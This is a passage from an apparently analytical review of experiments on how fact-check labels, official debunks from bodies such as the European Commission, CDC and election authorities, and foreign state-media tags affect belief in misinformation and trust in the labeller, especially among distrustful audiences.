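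Who applies a label seems to matter somewhat. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from news media, the public or AI did. *Journalistic interventions matter*, a survey of 1,003 US adults, found that people also expected professional fact-checkers' labels to work better than those of algorithms or other users. Martel and Rand's results may therefore show how labels work when they come from one of the better-regarded sources.

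### The penalty for debunking

A correction can change people's minds and still leave them suspicious of whoever made it. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Stein and Meyersohn, in which people distrusted journalists who corrected a claim more than journalists who confirmed one. The first experiment used claims on topics ranging from homelessness rates to fentanyl deaths. Dolan notes that the fact-checks came from a website known for its non-confrontational style, so a hectoring tone is unlikely to explain the result. The second used claims about products such as cooking hacks, which few people's political identities depend on. In Nieman Lab (2024), the researchers write that the extra distrust appeared across several types of product. Stein calls the effect "really robust", but says trust in the confirming articles was fairly high.

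However, these experiments compare articles that debunk a claim with articles that confirm one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of readers distrust a journalist who debunks a claim and 10% distrust one who confirms it. If 15% would have distrusted her before reading anything, debunking raises distrust by 5 points and confirming lowers it by 5. If the starting figure were 20%, debunking would leave distrust unchanged and confirming would lower it by 10 points. The experiments show that debunking earns journalists less trust than confirming does, but testing whether debunking lowers trust would require a third group that read no fact-check.

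News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes an experiment that did have such a group, though it dealt with an outlet's own mistake. Participants saw a tweet with the false claim that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then saw a correction from the CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, one from a third party, both, or neither. Corrections made beliefs more accurate, and the CBC's did so more than the third party's, but all of them lowered trust in the outlet's reporting. These readers had learned that the outlet had made a mistake, which is a sound reason to trust it less, whereas Stein and Meyersohn's readers had learned only that the journalist had caught someone else's error.

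Stein and Meyersohn suggest that journalists might reduce the penalty by giving more detail, avoiding attention-grabbing "debunking" language or phrasing corrections more positively. They leave these ideas for future studies to test, but more detail would at least meet the participants' demand for more evidence.

### Claims to be censored

Promoters of false claims can try to turn official disapproval to their advantage by saying that the authorities are hiding the truth. A warning makes a claim more believable only to people who think this of the labeller. Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, tested this tactic on 900 adults in Singapore in January 2024.

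The participants read false messages about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, except for a control group that read about the rules of baseball. Some messages were in plain language, and others had a formal tone, invented statistics and a table of results. Half of each kind ended with an extra paragraph that used capital letters and exclamation marks and accused the media and drug companies of censoring the facts.

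The accusation didn't make messages more credible. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, plain messages scored about 0.03 lower with it than without it, and scientific-looking messages about 0.06 lower. Kuru and Zhang call this a reduction in credibility in their summary, but in their detailed results they report only that credibility did not increase, which is the safer reading of such small differences. They had expected the accusation to increase credibility. People may have doubted that the speaker was being persecuted for telling the truth, or associated talk of censorship with cranks.

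People who believed that self-serving elites control science may have reacted differently. Among them, scientific-looking messages were associated with weaker intentions to get vaccinated when they included the accusation, and with stronger intentions when they did not. Kuru and Zhang call this finding provisional, and the sample was small for testing how three factors interact. The experiment also took place in Singapore, where most people trust public institutions, so it included few of the people the tactic is designed for.

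Participants also saw the accusation only in the message itself, with no label or removal notice that might have confirmed it. A visible government warning could make the same complaint more plausible. The message's capitals and exclamation marks also make the result harder to interpret, because they may have put off readers whom a calmer account of suppression would have persuaded.

### How far the results reach

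In nearly all these experiments, participants had to look at the correction. Hameleers (2022), in *I Don’t Believe Anything They Say Anymore!*, argues that this misrepresents distrustful citizens, who would normally avoid the sources that researchers show them. In his own first experiment, 728 Americans read a false article claiming that immigration was driving up crime, and some then read a rebuttal from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. People who distrusted the media found the false article more credible than others did, but he found no evidence that the rebuttal worked less well on them. He warns that these participants, too, could not avoid the rebuttal, and that they rated the claim only minutes after being told directly that it was false.

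Hameleers did not give his participants a choice of what to read, so his study did not test his argument about avoidance. Other evidence supports it. Martel and Rand's trust scale predicted who would choose to see warning labels. Nyhan cites a study of web browsing before the 2016 US election, in which only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. If the fact-check lowered those readers' belief by 27.6%, the average reduction among everyone who read the article would be less than 1%. Some of the other 97% may have avoided fact-checks, but many probably never came across one.

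This objection is much stronger for separate articles and official statements than for labels on posts. A label appears on the post itself, so distrustful users see it even if they never visit a fact-checker's website. They can still leave for a platform that doesn't label posts, and experiments that pay people to rate a fixed set of headlines can't measure how many would do so.

The labels in Martel and Rand's experiments were also unusually accurate. They appeared on false headlines, so a suspicious participant who checked them against his own knowledge would have found them right each time. Real fact-checkers sometimes flag true claims, and a single exposed mistake can greatly reduce trust, as it did for the unsure reader in the earlier example. The experiments therefore show how distrustful people respond to accurate labels, but not whether the effect would last if a few labels were wrong.

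Most participants also saw the labels or corrections in a single sitting. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that belief in corrected claims was still lower three weeks later, a longer wait than in most studies, but Nyhan concludes that the effects often fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had returned to its earlier level. Political leaders kept repeating the rumour, while the correction was mostly a one-time event. Repeating a correction might make its effect last, but each repetition could also slightly reduce trust in the labeller. Martel and Rand measured belief and sharing, not what people thought of fact-checkers after seeing their labels, so their results can't show whether the two effects would cancel out over months of use.

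Nearly all of this evidence is also American, and in the United States distrust of fact-checkers closely follows party lines. Where people distrust them for other reasons, such as a record of serving the government, the labels may work less well. Fact-checkers and journalists also have less at stake in most claims than a ministry or an election office does. A reader who suspects self-interest has more reason to discount a denial from the body under attack, so experiments that name a public body, such as one with the European Commission, are a harder test.

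## Experiments in which a public body issues the correction

Public bodies often correct claims about their own work, such as running a vaccination campaign or counting votes, so a sceptical reader has an obvious reason to suspect self-interest. To find out how much this matters, researchers have shown people the same correction with and without an official name on it, and tested messages that real agencies wrote for the public.

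### The European Commission's name

In October 2022, researchers tested whether people respond differently to a correction when they know it comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. They recruited 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland, each of whom read one of six misleading articles laid out like online news stories. Three articles made claims about climate change, such as that the planet hasn't warmed since 1998, and three made claims about COVID-19 vaccines, such as that they don't work.

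Some participants read a prebunk before the article. It described common misleading techniques but did not mention the claim they were about to see. Others read the article first and then a debunk, which described the same techniques and also rebutted the claim. The researchers put the Commission's name on some of these messages and gave no source for the rest. A control group read the article without any correction.

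The researchers then measured how far people agreed with the claim, how credible they found the article on a scale from 0 to 16, whether they would share it to endorse it, and whether they would share it to criticise it. Every version of the correction lowered agreement, roughly halving the odds of strong agreement. Every version also cut the article's credibility score by more than a point, but the effects on sharing were less consistent.

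| Change compared with no correction | Would share to endorse | Would share to criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Debunk, no source | −9.2 points | No clear change |
| Debunk, Commission named | −7.1 points | +4.2 points |
| Prebunk, no source | −5.8 points | +4.5 points |
| Prebunk, Commission named | −4.4 points | No clear change |

On average, naming the Commission made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The named versions look slightly worse at discouraging endorsement, but gaps this small could be due to chance. One likely reason the name made no significant difference is that the messages gave explanations, which readers could judge without relying on the Commission's word. The name might matter more on a bare "false" notice, which would give readers little else to judge by.

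The effect of naming the Commission as the source of a debunk depended on how much readers trusted the EU. Compared with a debunk that named no source, one from the Commission lowered the article's credibility more among people with high trust and less among people with low trust. This comparison can't show whether the Commission's debunk backfired. That would require distrustful people who read it to find the article more credible than distrustful people who read no correction.

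A rough calculation suggests that the named debunk would have backfired with few people. For each standard deviation by which a reader's trust fell below average, the named debunk lowered credibility by about 0.5 points less than the unnamed one. Suppose that an unnamed debunk lowers credibility by 1 point for every reader, and that the name makes no difference to a reader with average trust. The named debunk would then lower credibility by half a point for a reader one standard deviation below average, and would have no effect at two. If trust follows a bell curve, only about 2% of people are more distrustful than that. But the 0.5-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.94 points. At the upper end, the named debunk would stop working at about one standard deviation below average, leaving about 16% of people at risk of backfire.

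The pattern was clear only in Greece and much smaller in the other three countries. The researchers found nothing similar for prebunks or for either kind of sharing. The named debunk seemed to be better at reducing agreement with the claim among people with high trust, but this result disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education and politics.

Another problem is that the researchers asked about trust in the EU at the end of the experiment. Someone who found the debunk patronising might then have reported less trust in the EU, and so counted as distrustful only because the debunk had failed. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but chose the order because asking about trust first might have reminded people of the EU and changed how they read the messages. Asking several days earlier would have reduced both problems.

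Asking about trust late in the survey does have one advantage, because the answers can show whether a debunk reduced trust. People who had read a debunk rated their trust in the EU 0.26 points higher on a ten-point scale than the control group did, and the researchers found no sign that the Commission's name reduced trust. The control group may have had less trust because it had just read an uncorrected article that attacked experts or alleged a conspiracy. If so, the debunks restored some of the trust that the article had taken away. Either way, the Commission's corrections did not reduce trust, at least not within the twenty minutes or so that people spent on the survey.

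All six articles were misleading, so the experiment can't show whether the corrections also made people doubt true articles, as the researchers acknowledge. The next two experiments, both on Zika, differ partly because only one team looked for this effect.

### Zika corrections in the United States and Brazil

In 2016, a rumour spread that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the Zika outbreak in the Americas. Vraga and Bode (2018), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, tested whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, could correct it. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the study, there were 1,384 participants.

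College students looked at a simulated Twitter feed. In most versions, an unknown user shared a USA Today story blaming the mosquitoes, and then another user, the CDC, or both in turn replied with a correction. The control group saw the same feed without anything about Zika. All the replies contained the same information, so any difference in their effects came from who posted them and in what order.

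A correction from one unknown user had no effect. The CDC's reply lowered belief in the rumour below its level in the control group, which had not seen the rumour. Belief fell further when the CDC replied after another user. When a user repeated the correction after the CDC, the effect was slightly smaller than with the CDC alone. Vraga reports on a London School of Economics blog that this extra reply confused some people who had not believed the rumour to begin with.

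The CDC's corrections worked best on students who had believed the rumour beforehand, and its credibility did not fall, even among them. But the CDC was then one of the best-regarded parts of the US government, and a student can believe a rumour about mosquitoes without distrusting the agency. The result therefore shows that a trusted agency can correct people who disagree with it, but does not show what happens when people distrust the agency.

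Another American experiment supports the finding that an official source helps. Van der Meer and Jin (2020), in *Seeking Formula for Misinformation Treatment in Public Health Crises*, gave 700 people false information about an outbreak and then a correction from a government health agency, a news outlet or a social peer. Corrections from the agency and the news outlet improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more than corrections from peers did. Detailed factual corrections also made people more willing to protect themselves than brief rebuttals did.

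The results were much worse in Brazil, where Zika had done far more damage. *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks* (Carey, Chi and colleagues, 2020) began with a nationally representative survey. According to Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking “Fake News” about Epidemics Might Do More Harm*, more than 63% of the 1,532 respondents believed that genetically modified mosquitoes spread the disease. More than half blamed childhood vaccinations or a chemical that kills mosquito larvae for the rise in microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads.

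The researchers then ran online experiments in which some Brazilians read a message about Zika myths based on information from the World Health Organization (WHO). The message did not reduce belief in the myths, and it lowered belief in six of nine true facts about the epidemic. Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) reports that this drop in accurate beliefs appeared in both the 2017 and the 2018 data, which makes a chance result unlikely. A correction about yellow fever, tested in 2018 just after a severe outbreak, was more effective. Neither correction made people more willing to protect themselves or to support mosquito control.

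Carey and colleagues suggest that the Zika message may have produced a "tainted truth" effect, in which a warning that some of what people have heard is wrong makes them doubt the rest. This would explain why belief in true facts fell, but not why belief in the myths held steady, since a general rise in doubt should have lowered both. In an invented example, 70% of people accept a true fact about Zika and 50% accept a myth before the message, and afterward 60% accept the fact and 50% still accept the myth. Their d', which measures how well they tell true from false, would fall from 0.52 to 0.25, so they would have become less accurate as well as more doubtful. One speculative explanation is that the message made the myths more familiar by repeating them, and this cancelled out the extra doubt.

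### Why the Zika results differ

The two studies may disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Vraga and Bode asked their students about the causes of Zika, so they could have missed a loss of belief in other facts, such as how the virus passes between people. The studies clearly conflict only on whether a correction reduces belief in the rumour it addresses.

Vraga offered one explanation for that conflict when she told Scientific American that clearer cues about the source might have helped in Brazil. Readers can easily see when a reply comes from the CDC's Twitter account. But the Commission's debunks worked as well on average without a named source as with one, so a missing name can't be enough to make a correction fail. Naming the source may matter more when the correction would otherwise seem to come from a stranger on Twitter than when it is a carefully written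 text that already looks authoritative.

Another possible explanation is that Brazilians knew yellow fever much better than Zika. People who already know a lot about a disease may be able to drop one false belief without questioning everything else. Yet Zika was at least as new to American students, and they accepted the CDC's correction, so novelty can't fully explain the difference either.

The corrections also differed in format. The CDC replied directly below a single story and addressed one claim. Readers of a message about myths learn that much of what people say about the disease is wrong, which gives them a better reason to doubt everything they have heard. The Brazilians had also lived through an epidemic in which most people believed the mosquito rumour, according to the survey, and friends and relatives had probably repeated it to them for months. Many of the students had no such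 attachment to the rumour. These differences seem the most promising explanations, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

The Brazilian results describe Brazilians in general, not specifically those who distrusted the WHO, so a health agency could cause spillover even among people who do not distrust it. Carey and colleagues measured this harm because they asked about true facts as well as myths, which the Commission and CDC experiments did not do.

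### A framing that backfired among political cynics

Zhang, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Social Media Misinformation Wars*, ran survey experiments on how health authorities should debunk false claims on social media, with a total of 2,769 participants in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United States. They varied whether people received the debunk as a sponsored post, an AI recommendation or something a peer had shared, how the message framed the issue, and which social cues were attached to it. They also looked directly at people with a low opinion of those in power, by measuring political cynicism and belief in conspiracy theories.

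Sponsored messages did better than AI recommendations. Causal framing, which presents an issue in terms of causes and effects, backfired among political cynics in Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In the United States, people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories viewed a message and its source more favorably when a peer shared it.

The result for cynics does not prove that official debunks make distrustful people believe false claims more. The outcomes in these experiments included how people rated the message and its source, and a cynic can dislike an official explanation without becoming more convinced of the rumour. The experiments were also designed to compare ways of debunking, so a framing that does worse than another among cynics might still do better than no debunk.

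The number of possible comparisons is another reason for caution. Three message features, two traits and three places give 18 combinations, and about one of these would look real by chance at the usual threshold for significance. The same framing caused trouble in both Hong Kong and the Netherlands, which are very different places, so chance is a less likely explanation. If the result holds up, it complicates the usual advice to explain why a claim is false, because cynics may see a longer causal explanation from officials as one more thing the authorities want them to believe.

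### Corrections about election fraud

False claims of election fraud are a harder case for official corrections because they usually accuse the people who would have to rebut them. After losing power, Donald Trump in the United States and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil told supporters that fraud was widespread. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested two responses in both countries. Two of them, John Carey and Brendan Nyhan, had also worked on the Brazilian Zika experiments.

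One response quoted politicians and judges speaking against their own side's interest. In the United States these were Republicans who had rejected Trump's claims, including his attorney general. In Brazil they included Bolsonaro's son and the president of the Chamber of Deputies. The other was a prebunk, based on official material, that explained how the authorities protect mail ballots, drop boxes and voting machines. The American version came from CISA, the federal agency that also joined the statement about the Bucks County video, and the Brazilian version came from the country's electoral court. A placebo group read about sauces and hiking.

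The American experiment had 3,772 participants and ran just before the 2022 midterms. The Brazilian one had 2,949 and ran in February 2023, a few weeks after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress.

| Share of people who | Placebo | Read politicians from the losing side | Read the official prebunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said Biden rightfully won in 2020 (all Americans) | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Said the same (Republicans) | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
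| Had confidence in Brazil's 2022 election (all Brazilians) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Had the same confidence (the third warmest towards Bolsonaro) | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

The doubters changed their beliefs at least as much as everyone else. Among Republicans, the prebunk raised acceptance of Biden's victory by 6 points, although it came from a federal agency in Biden's own administration. Material from Republican politicians and judges raised it by 11 points. The likelihood ratio would predict this larger effect, since these sources had every reason to welcome real evidence of fraud. In Brazil, the official prebunk raised confidence as much as statements from Bolsonaro's allies did, and it reduced belief in fraud more. Carey and colleagues think the allies' statements may have been less compelling because they dated from just after the vote, whereas the American material included court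 rulings and a detailed report.

This pattern partly reflects how far participants' answers could still move. In the American experiment, 61% of participants had already given the strongest possible answer in favour of Biden's victory before they read anything, so no message could have strengthened their answer. The larger effects among doubters therefore don't mean that doubters are easier to persuade, but they do make it hard to argue that official corrections backfire among Republicans or Bolsonaro supporters as groups.

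Carey and colleagues write that fewer Bolsonaro supporters believed false statements about the election after either correction, but the percentages they print (54.1% and 55.0%, against 39.7% for the placebo group) would mean that more did. They probably printed the numbers in the wrong order, because their statistical tests show that the prebunk reduced belief in false statements, with little sign that this effect depended on feelings about Bolsonaro.

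When the researchers questioned the Americans again in December and January, the effects of the Republican sources had mostly become too small to detect. People who had read the prebunk still thought fraud was less common in December. It is uncertain whether the prebunk's effect really lasted longer, because none of the later estimates differed measurably from the original ones.

### When a forewarning weakens the correction

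Each article in the American prebunk opened with a forewarning that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics" to confuse voters. Advocates of prebunking often consider such forewarnings essential because they are supposed to put people on their guard. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested this by giving some of the same Americans the prebunk with the forewarning, others the prebunk without it, and others a placebo.

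The prebunk's factual content reduced false beliefs. Among Republicans, 41.3% of the placebo group believed false statements about elections, compared with 19.7% of those who read the prebunk without a forewarning and 24.4% of those who read it with one. The forewarning also made Republicans worse at telling true statements from false ones, though they still did better than the placebo group. Because the placebo group received no correction, the comparison shows clearly that the forewarning weakened the prebunk's effect but did not make it backfire.

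Carey and colleagues suspect that the forewarning reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom many of them consider biased. Republicans could easily take "politically-motivated groups" to mean their own side, and would then have reason to question the writer's motives. The federal agencies' statement about the Bucks County video also contained a forewarning, but it accused Russia. The reaction to the first forewarning doesn't show whether accusing a foreign state causes less resentment.

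The prebunks changed beliefs about particular facts much more than they changed confidence in elections. A voter could learn, for example, that officials test voting machines before using them without becoming much more confident in the system as a whole. In the placebo group, 86.8% had confidence in the 2022 election, compared with 86.8% or 87.1% after the prebunk, depending on the version.

### Videos by election officials

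Election officials can also try to build trust without rebutting anyone. After the 2020 election, many began making short videos about how they run elections. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?*, by Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, reports a test of ten videos on 8,338 people in November 2022, just after the midterms. The researchers worked with officials in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County, California. The videos ranged from a Fox News interview with the Texas secretary of state to a plain guide to voting in person in Georgia. Control groups watched a car or insurance advertisement.

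Watching a roughly 30-second video from their own state or county raised people's trust in their state's elections by 0.12 points on a four-point scale. That is a large effect for a single short video, equal to about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The effect ranged from 0.07 points in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas.

The results suggest that participants were not merely giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, even though showing a reassuring video between two rounds of questions about trust made the survey's purpose fairly obvious. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported more trust in both their own state's elections and other states' elections. Instead, local videos raised trust in local elections much more than trust in other states' elections, while videos from Virginia and from Maricopa County, Arizona,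 raised trust in other states' elections by 0.047 points and left people's trust in their own state's elections almost unchanged.

Republicans responded as much as Democrats did. Gaudette and colleagues also asked about trust before showing any video, and found no sign that people who strongly distrusted elections reacted differently from the rest. They contrast this with earlier studies in which corrections about voter fraud backfired among Republicans. The results may have differed because the videos mostly told people something new rather than telling them they were wrong. Few Americans know how officials protect elections. In an earlier survey, only 15% knew that officials verify signatures, while 64% said that knowing this would make them more confident. This explanation also fits the finding that journalists earn more trust by confirming claims than by correcting them.

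However, people in the national sample trusted local and state election officials most on the fairness of elections. About half chose them, compared with 17% who chose leaders of their own party. The videos therefore show what a relatively trusted body can do among people who doubt elections, and it is unclear whether the FBI or CISA would have done as well with the same script. Participants also didn't see a politician attack the videos, as many voters would outside the experiment, and the researchers don't know how long the effects lasted.

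In *Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?*, Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore tried to compare messengers directly by giving people the same message from one of twelve invented Twitter accounts, including an election official, a fact-checker, a celebrity and a pastor. But the 2022 election ended before they had recruited as many people as they had planned. They had 618 participants, or about 50 for each account. Only 288 of them believed the misinformation, or 24 for each account, which is too few to detect anything but very large differences between messengers.

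### Doubting a claim and distrusting the labeller

Except possibly among the cynics in Hong Kong and the Netherlands, none of these experiments found that an official correction made a distrustful group believe a false claim more than no correction would have. How reassuring this is depends on how the researchers identified distrustful people. Vraga and Bode picked out students who believed the rumour, and Carey and colleagues picked out Republicans, Bolsonaro supporters and people who believed in fraud. These people may not distrust the body that corrects them. A Republican can think that Democrats stole votes in Philadelphia and still trust the clerk who counts votes in his own town.

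Results were less favorable to official corrections when researchers sorted people by their opinion of institutions. Naming the Commission as the source made a debunk less effective among people who distrusted the EU, and one official framing had an unwanted effect among political cynics. The election videos are the best contrary evidence, because Gaudette and colleagues measured trust in elections beforehand, which is probably close to trust in the people who run them. However, someone who distrusts elections in general may still trust local officials.

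When a distrusted public body corrects a claim and gives its reasons, the correction therefore most likely has a weaker effect, much as fact-checkers' labels do. The evidence is weaker for public bodies, because the only experiment that compared the same debunk with and without an official name measured trust at the end. As with the labels, group averages could also hide backfire among a small minority. The Commission experiment included a control group, so researchers could use its data to compare the named debunk with no correction among people who distrust the EU. A new experiment that measured trust in the Commission a week beforehand would give clearer evidence.

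## Experiments on calling information foreign or hostile

A hostile-source label identifies who is behind a claim but, unlike the European Commission's debunks, gives no reasons to think the claim is false. Readers have to work out for themselves why the source is making the claim and whether it is likely to be false.

How much a reader should doubt a claim after learning that a foreign source is spreading it depends on how that source chooses its material. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 40% chance of being false, then learns that Russian operators are spreading it. If he thinks they are three times as likely to spread such a claim when it is false as when it is true, his estimate should rise to 67%. If he thinks they spread anything that embarrasses the US government, true or false, it should stay at 40%. His estimate also depends on how far he trusts the attribution. In the first case,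 if he thinks the attribution has only an even chance of being right, and would stay at 40% if it were wrong, his estimate should rise to about 53%.

A reader who doubts a claim because its source is labelled foreign will be misled whenever the source is right. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) used a state-media tweet reporting that Taiwanese television had apologised for mistakenly announcing a Chinese attack on Taipei. Independent fact-checkers rated the tweet true. A reader who raised his estimate of the chance that it was false from 40% to 67% because of a "China state-affiliated media" tag would have reasoned sensibly, but the squared error of his estimate would have grown from 0.16 to 0.44.

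A hostile-source label can also sound like an accusation against people at home, because foreign operators often repeat what some of them already say. In July 2023 J. D. Vance, then a US senator, said in a speech that he didn't want to impoverish American grandparents to send Ukraine's president another yacht. Five months later, a front for Russian intelligence published the false yacht rumour as news, and American outlets later described Republicans as parroting Russian propaganda. Anyone who had heard the rumour from Vance first would know that this description was wrong about him. In early 2024 Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called demands for a ceasefire in Gaza "Mr. Putin's message" and said that some protesters were connected to Russia, though she thought others were sincere. Protesters with no connection to Russia could check that suspicion against their own experience.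 People rarely have such direct evidence about a fact-check, so a careless hostile-source label may damage trust more than a fact-check would among the people it seems to describe.

### Tags that few people notice

YouTube began labelling state-funded channels in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two experiments with American participants that tested YouTube's label for the Russian broadcaster RT, which read "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government". Some participants watched an RT video without a label, some saw YouTube's label beneath it, and some saw the same words on the screen for ten seconds before and after the video. A control group watched a video about birdwatching.

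In an April 2020 experiment with 580 participants, YouTube's label, then a pale grey box, did not increase the share of people who knew that RT was state-funded. YouTube had changed the box to blue by the July experiment, which had 1,275 participants. Of those who saw the blue label, 51% knew about the funding, about 10 points more than without a label. Among people who saw the on-screen version of the label, 64% knew.

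The July video accused elite news outlets of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a label, it lowered trust in mainstream media by 5% compared with the birdwatching video. With YouTube's label, the drop was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.08). With the on-screen label, there was no detectable drop. Directly comparing labelled and unlabelled viewers would give stronger evidence than comparing each group with the control group. YouTube's label also lowered trust in news on social media and in outlets people seldom encounter, even though it concerned only one broadcaster and many unfamiliar outlets are honest.

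Labels on accounts that hide their origin could work differently, because they expose a deception. A reader who doesn't dislike Russia may still doubt a post after learning that a Russian agent posing as a Texan wrote it. In *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021) tested such labels on 1,483 Americans in October 2020. Democrats saw a meme accusing Republicans of suppressing votes, and Republicans saw one accusing Democrats of fraud. Some of the memes had a conspicuous warning beside them that the platform had traced the account to the "Russian government" or to a "foreign government".

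| Reduction in the probability of calling the post truthful | "Foreign government" | "Russian government" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on Twitter | 26.4% | 23.2% |
| Republicans on Twitter | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Democrats on Facebook | No clear effect | 18.6% |
| Republicans on Facebook | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The experiment can't show why Republicans on Facebook seemed resistant to the alerts. Participants saw the platform they preferred, so the Facebook and Twitter groups differed in age and probably in much else. The two parties also judged different claims, and the 1,483 participants were split into twelve groups of only about 124 each. Arnold and colleagues did not separate people by how much they trusted the platform issuing the alert, which would have been the most useful comparison for explaining resistance. They also did not put alerts on true posts, so some of the alerts'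 apparent success could be a general readiness to doubt anything foreign.

The country named in a label also matters. In *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2023) ran two experiments on people's intentions to engage with Facebook posts, and compared actual engagement before and after Facebook introduced its "state-controlled media" label in June 2020. The label reduced engagement if people noticed it and had a poor opinion of the country, as with Russia and China. It may have increased engagement if they liked the country, as with Canada. People seem to have used the label as a cue to the country's reputation, which is at best a rough guide to whether a particular post is true. More people noticed the label after training, which ordinary users don't get. The label in Facebook's feed is only small text, according to *State-Controlled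 Media*, a review by the advocacy group Accountable Tech.

Betzer and colleagues tested tags in the form Twitter used, small grey text under the account's name. In May 2022 they showed 2,555 Americans 16 tweets, one at a time. Six appeared to come from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that few participants had heard of, and three of those were false. Different groups saw the six tweets with a Chinese tag, a Serbian tag, a tag naming no country, or no tag. Another group saw "false information" labels on the false tweets instead.

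On a four-point scale of accuracy, the false state-media tweets scored 1.92 on average without tags and 1.96 with them. Fact-check labels lowered the score to 1.73. Given the large sample, the tags are unlikely to have reduced belief by more than about 0.03 points, a seventh of the effect of the fact-check labels. The tags also had no measurable effect on belief in the true tweets or on trust in the Global Times.

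The most likely reason is that people overlooked the tags. In each tagged group, between 15% and 31% correctly recalled the tag, while 11% of the untagged group recalled one that wasn't there. In the fact-check group, 52% recalled the fact-check label. More than four in five participants could pick out a tweet they had seen, so most had been paying attention. The labels were much harder to miss in the earlier experiments by Arnold and colleagues and in Nassetta and Gross's on-screen version.

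One result suggests a backfire effect. The Chinese and Serbian tags raised belief in the false tweets by about 0.12 points among the third of participants who had said beforehand that they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that Betzer and colleagues had not committed to it before seeing the data, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than their main results are. The effect is also puzzlingly large. If 31% of this group noticed the Serbian tag, as in the whole sample, those people must have raised their ratings by about 0.4 points on average. That would be at least as strong as the effect of the fact-check labels on the people who noticed them.

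People who think of state media as official and well resourced would take a "state-affiliated media" tag as a recommendation, so the result, if real, has little to do with distrust of Twitter. A label explaining that the government controls what the outlet publishes might prevent this misreading.

Twitter dropped the tags in April 2023, soon after putting one on NPR, the US public radio network. *X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023), a review for the ratings company NewsGuard, found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state sources then rose by 70%. Removing the tags is unlikely to explain the whole rise if few users had noticed them. The platform may also have changed which accounts it recommended over the same period.

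### Who makes the accusation

Each of the tag experiments kept the same labeller throughout, whereas Chaudoin and Lim varied the accuser in large survey experiments in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia. Participants read an accusation that Russia had violated international law. It persuaded some groups when it came from the International Criminal Court. The same accusation from the United States failed to persuade and often backfired, which Chaudoin and Lim attribute to the country's lack of credibility as an accuser.

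This is better evidence that a distrusted labeller can cause backfire than anything in the research on fact-checkers' labels. However, it concerns a state's conduct rather than the truth of a particular piece of information. People may also have resented hearing the accusation from a country they consider guilty of the same thing, and that resentment can make them more sympathetic to Russia without changing their view of what Russia did. Still, the result suggests that a government that wants foreign audiences to reject Russian material may do better to give its evidence to a body those audiences trust than to make the accusation itself.

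### A rebuttal in Taiwan

People can also suspect a hostile source when nobody has named one. In December 2019, weeks before a presidential election in Taiwan, Bauer and Wilson tested how 561 Taiwanese people reacted to a real rumour (*Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, 2022). It claimed that President Tsai Ing-wen's government was considering leasing Taiping Island, which Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, to the United States as a military outpost. One group read only the rumour, another also read the foreign ministry's rebuttal, and a control group read neither. The rumour and the rebuttal did not mention China.

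The rebuttal's effect on the rumour's credibility fell just short of statistical significance, and people who read it still rated the rumour above 3 on a seven-point scale. But the rebuttal clearly raised support for Taiwanese independence. It did so among supporters of both Tsai's camp, which leans towards independence, and the opposition camp led by the Kuomintang (KMT), which has closer relations with Beijing. This was the only result that remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

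Bauer and Wilson conclude that people associate political rumours with Beijing, so a rebuttal makes them feel that their country is under attack. In written answers, many participants did describe false news from China as a threat to Taiwan's autonomy. Alternatively, an official statement about a disputed island may stir national feeling regardless of who started the rumour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing rebuttals on a subject unrelated to territory, some that mention China and some that don't.

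In the experiment, opponents of the government showed little sign of rejecting its rebuttal. The rebuttal significantly reduced the rumour's credibility among supporters of the opposition camp but not among supporters of the government's camp, although both groups were small. Approval of Tsai's party was also higher among people who read the rebuttal than among those who read only the rumour. On this evidence, the correction did not reduce trust in the government.

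If official rebuttals move voters towards the governing party's position on independence, the opposition has some reason to ask whether officials choose which rumours to rebut with that in mind. At the time, Tsai was campaigning for a law against interference by "foreign hostile forces", with penalties for spreading disinformation, and the KMT objected that her party would use it against political opponents.

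### News of interference in elections

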